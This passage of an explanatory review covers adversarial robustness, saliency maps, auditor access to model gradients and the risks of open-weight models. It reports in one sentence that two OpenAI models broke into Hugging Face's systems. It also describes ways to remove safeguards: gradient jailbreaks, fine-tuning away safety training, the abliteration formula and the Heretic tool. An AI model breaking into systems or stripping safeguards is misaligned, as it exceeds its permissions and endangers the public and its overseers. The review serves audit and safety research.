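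*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derived the best attack on a small linear network from the angles between its features. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same attack, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its categories perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The transfer of attacks between networks also depended on the angles: 98% transferred between networks that had learned nearly identical arrangements, compared with 5% between networks with unrelated ones.

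The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer to represent the ten CIFAR-10 categories in two dimensions. The angles between the categories' representations predicted how attacks affected the other categories, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

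The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. In a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up made this likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attacker's budget works out to roughly 1, enough to overwhelm any of them. Stevinson and colleagues disagree that robustness is a property of the feature itself. They argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features share its direction.

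### Lost accuracy and less stable maps

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report that accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of accuracy require much larger gradients, which make a network easier to attack.

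Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training improves saliency maps by concentrating them on fewer pixels and making them change less when one adds random noise to the picture. But it can worsen what they call output-side stability, meaning that the maps change more relative to the change in the model's output. Two pictures with nearly the same logits can then get noticeably different maps.

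Their fix is a small block after the network's first stage that blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. For a one-layer model, they prove that the change in the gradient is at most proportional to the curvature of the activation function, and they expect the blur to reduce curvature in deeper networks. The table shows their measure of output-side instability, so lower is better.

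| Dataset and explanation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Clothing, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

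The blur recovers only part of the loss in every row, and almost none of it for plain gradients on CIFAR-10. A second table in the same paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, and 4.16 would be better than the result for ordinary training. Some of the apparent instability may also come from the measure, because adversarial training makes the logits change less, so the same change in the map looks larger by comparison.

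Bhusal and colleagues showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. For sufficiency as an explanation, the average ratings were 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. For trust, they were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. These ratings show which maps people prefer, but they don't measure whether the maps are faithful. To test faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels. Adversarial training usually matched or beat ordinary training on this test, but the blur slightly lowered the scores of Integrated Gradients on two of the three datasets.

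Retraining also produces a different model, whose maps are poor evidence about the one already in use.

### Language models

All the experiments in this section used pictures or synthetic data, so they are not direct evidence about language models. Architecture may not be the main obstacle to extending the results to language models, since Ganz and colleagues got good results with a vision transformer. Superposition is also likely in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers to predict which of more than 128,000 tokens comes next.

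A developer could penalise a language model's gradients with respect to its token embeddings, but the penalty limits only the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. It is also harder to define a readable gradient for text than for images. A person can see whether an image gradient looks like a cat, but an embedding gradient can't be compared with a picture. A test would need another standard, such as whether the tokens with the largest gradients are the ones whose replacement changes the answer.

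## Who should be given gradient access

A model's developer has three main options: publish the weights, which lets anyone compute gradients; keep the weights private but let selected outsiders compute gradients; or share only the model's outputs. The second option matters most to auditors, the outside experts who check a model for dangerous or unlawful behaviour. Unlike an attacker, who needs only one input that works, an auditor has to judge how many failures remain after a search stops finding them.

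### Why auditors want gradients

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need gradients both to find failures and to explain them. A single query can expose a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. Finding no failures is therefore stronger evidence when the search was strong, and on image models gradients make the search much stronger. Casper and colleagues add that many black-box attacks only approximate a gradient that the developer could compute in one backward pass.

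The argument is weaker for language models. In early 2024, some of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots were prompts that researchers had built with an open model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues have since had more success with methods that use no gradients. Casper and colleagues had already accepted that such methods were competitive on text, but pointed out that gradient searches find different failures, such as gibberish strings that a person would be very unlikely to try. A second method is therefore useful to an auditor, though it adds little for an attacker who already has a working prompt.

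Gradients also allow latent space attacks, which change a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Activations are continuous, so the attacker can take small steps, as with pixels. If a model behaves safely under every small change to its activations, it also behaves safely on any prompt whose effect stays within that range. But an attack may succeed with activations that no real prompt produces.

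Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of access for interpretation with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect examples in which the model doesn't pander. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't adapt its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a list of answers that don't pander, although a weak classifier might miss information that the model uses.

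The table condenses their list of techniques to the lowest level of access that each one requires.

| Technique | Lowest access level |
|---|---|
| Test sets, manual attacks, gradient-free attacks, attacks transferred from other models | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Grey-box |
| Gradient attacks, and hybrids of gradient and other attacks | De facto white-box |
| Latent space attacks | De facto white-box |
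| Tracing the model's internal mechanisms | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | De facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | White-box |

Only the last technique requires the auditor to hold the weights, and an auditor rarely needs it.

### Computing gradients remotely

Under de facto white-box access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor sends a computation, such as a backward pass from a chosen logit, and the server runs it and returns the result. Casper and colleagues point to an early partial example, a service that let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. They also describe a version for more complicated audits:

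1. The developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data, with no restrictions on their use.
2. The auditor writes and debugs the tests on these.
3. The auditor submits the finished tests, and the developer's servers run them on the real model and data.

Weights can be exposed even if they never leave the server. Casper and colleagues warn that a server which returns each weight multiplied by the activation entering it may allow the weights to be reconstructed. If the product is 1.2 and the auditor knows that the activation is 0.4, the weight is 3. Derivatives can reveal even more. An auditor who may request any internal derivative can read off a layer's weights one row at a time, just as a linear model's gradient reveals its weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 4,096 backward passes would return all 16.8 million weights. Sharing a small subset of the weights, however,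 is unlikely to be a serious risk. A rule against sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

Many audits could avoid the problem by keeping the gradients on the server too. In a search for harmful prompts, for example, the server could use gradients to choose the candidates and return only the prompts and replies. In attribution patching, it could return the scores of the top hundred components. This would suit a planned test better than open-ended research, where investigators don't yet know what to ask for. Casper and colleagues say that designing a flexible, thorough and secure interface is an open research problem.

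### On-site and legal safeguards

An auditor who needs full access could work at the developer's offices, on machines the developer controls. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Working on site is more flexible than sending requests to a server, and it makes the model harder to copy, but the auditors have to travel.

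The legal model comes from financial auditing, where auditors sign non-disclosure clauses, train in handling confidential material, agree on the terms of each engagement in advance and follow rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that under similar rules, AI auditors need not be a greater risk than a company's own staff. Staff may even be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Casper and colleagues are less sure that, without support from the law, a company could get outsiders to follow its rules as reliably as employees do.

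Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add practical measures from other industries. A company can give auditors accounts that expire automatically, limit their access to what their task requires, and log every file they open and every operation they run. This takes staff time, which the company may not have just before a release. Auditors who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

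None of these safeguards protects the auditor from a dishonest developer. A server could run a different model from the one customers use, or one whose gradients the developer has manipulated with a facade network. The auditor has to check that the gradients lead to correct predictions about the deployed model's behaviour.

### How much access is worth

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious, arguing that auditors should always get black-box access but often don't need full access to everything a developer used to build a system. An output definitely comes from the system, whereas evidence from the internals may be harder to interpret. Output-based tests also work on any kind of model and cost less to repeat. The paper accepts that some audits need more access, such as to token probabilities.

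Sarah Cen, one of its two authors, later helped measure what further access adds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, the probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it had and how many parameters it contained, and trained it 64 times for each combination. The lowest level of access was the model's outputs. Higher levels added raw scores or probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output.

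**Fairness.** The first audit estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\text{average prediction for group 1} - \text{average prediction for group 2}\,\big|.$$

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between average outputs and the hidden layers provide little extra information about it.

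**Manipulation.** In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute input so that it reversed the prediction but had a logit of similar size, which made the switch hard to notice. They measured the probe's success by the probability that it scores a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

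With predictions alone, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other settings, the logit added 0.08 to the score, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Even with all these gains, the probe scored only about 0.69. The simulated developer also passed on the substitute input's activations unaltered, but a real developer might alter those too.

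The third audit tested lie detection on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe used a question and the model's reply to classify whether the reply was a lie. In the training examples, the system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

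More training data partly made up for less access. A probe without access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts, slightly less than the 0.92 of a probe with access to one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With both that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule based on one model could require too much or too little access to another.

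With all the data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on. On one kind, in which a model under pressure gives an answer it would not normally give, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and access to the hidden layers made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information let the probes specialise in the lies they had trained on. An auditor who tested the probes only on those lies would have greatly overestimated how well they detect other kinds.

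These experiments used activations but not gradients or weights, and they didn't include a search for inputs that make a model fail. The results show that access to internals helps some audits more than others, but they don't test Casper and colleagues' claim that gradients help auditors find failures. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Goyal and colleagues mention an exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't separate the value of gradients from the value of the training data.

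A developer could use such results to decide what access an auditor needs for a given question. An audit of unequal treatment may need thousands of queries but no access to the model's internals, whereas an audit for hidden behaviour probably needs activations. Gradients are most useful when the auditor has to search a large space, either for an input that causes a failure or for the component responsible for one.

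### What evaluators get in 2026

Most outside evaluators get much less access than they would need to compute gradients. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that, as of December 2025, most had only black-box access, usually the same as any customer's. Some government institutes had also seen models' written reasoning and internal documents. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model. Companies had sometimes offered parts of grey-box access, such as token probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Time was also limited, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

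Access remained narrow even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, which the evaluation group METR published in August. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

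Some companies are now considering embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with much deeper access. However, Goyal and colleagues note that there would be few such evaluators, and that they would be less independent than outsiders with less access.

The rules do little to change this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues match the code's three standards to three levels of access:

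| Standard in the EU code | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| State of the art | Also token probabilities and fine-tuning | At least 20 business days |
| More innovative methods | Also activations, gradients and custom training objectives | More than 20 business days |

On this reading, a company can meet the minimum standard without providing gradients, but a week of testing is much shorter than the 20 business days that the code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

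American rules focus more on reporting and on particular uses. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them so narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, that the Hugging Face break-in did not count. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and this kind of audit can rely mostly on outputs. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set audit requirements for the most advanced developers.

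Casper and colleagues doubt that companies will offer more access voluntarily, because a thorough audit can embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. They also warn that a weak audit may be worse than none if it makes the public trust an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues recommend access in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence people want to place in it. They think the strictest audits, which could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. Until they are, an audit report should at least state what access the auditors had, so that readers can judge how much a clean result means.

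### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone permanent access to its gradients. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. A company can close an auditor's account, but it can't delete downloaded copies of the weights.

Strangers who receive a model's weights can change them, which is probably more dangerous than having its input gradients. Changing the weights is often easier than searching for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs a long search for each attack, whereas a single round of fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests in general. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Fine-tuning uses parameter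 gradients, so a defence that spoils only the input gradients wouldn't prevent it.

A popular method called abliteration doesn't even need gradients. It runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, averages the activations for each group, and treats the difference as the direction $r$ that represents refusal, scaled to length 1. It then edits each table of weights $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

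$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W.$$

The edited weights can no longer produce any output along the direction $r$, so the model mostly stops refusing. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The creator of Heretic, a program that removes safeguards, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) also reports the creator's account of removing the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

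Better safeguards have not solved the problem so far. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers at the university, the nonprofit FAR.AI and other institutions tested 21 leading open-weight language models and could tamper with all of them. Some models need little tampering. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop software exploits even with its safeguards in place.

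These figures show how easily people can obtain a model without safeguards, but not how much harm they do with it. People may download one for research or fiction as well as crime. There is less evidence about actual use. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of open-source language model deployments over 293 days. According to Carrier Management (2026), they found potential uses for hacking, harassment and other abuse, and warned that criminals could take over the computers running the models to send spam or spread disinformation.

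The possible harm grows as open models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is closing its capability gap with the United States. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, puts open models only a few months behind the best closed ones. It also describes a report in which Anthropic called Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia, whose Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of open ones, sells the chips that run them.

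Researchers still have strong reasons to want open weights. Most of the language model experiments described earlier, from attribution patching to the first gradient attacks on chatbots, used models whose weights anyone can download, as did Goyal and colleagues' study of lies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) lists more open research and testing among the benefits of open weights, and unlimited modification and irreversible spread among the risks. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor who worked on the Waterloo study, calls open-weight models essential to research and accountability and notes that closed models may share the weaknesses her team found. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a few companies from concentrating power.

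Open models can also help defenders. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that a Chinese open-source model offered a defensive solution in that incident. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigns for open models, argues in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* that the incident shows how open models make cyber defence easier. One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, but it shows that withholding weights can also harm security.

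Remote access to gradients would preserve some of the research benefit for models too dangerous to release. It would not replace open weights, because the developer would still choose the researchers and could end their access at any time. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for models that could do little damage even without their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly supports openness where people can manage the risks, and calls for public investment in the ability to monitor and respond to misuse.

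A developer who decides to publish a model's weights can still delay the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's announcement that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks might be enough to fix a flaw found in testing, but the Waterloo results suggest that people who download the weights could still remove the improved safeguards.
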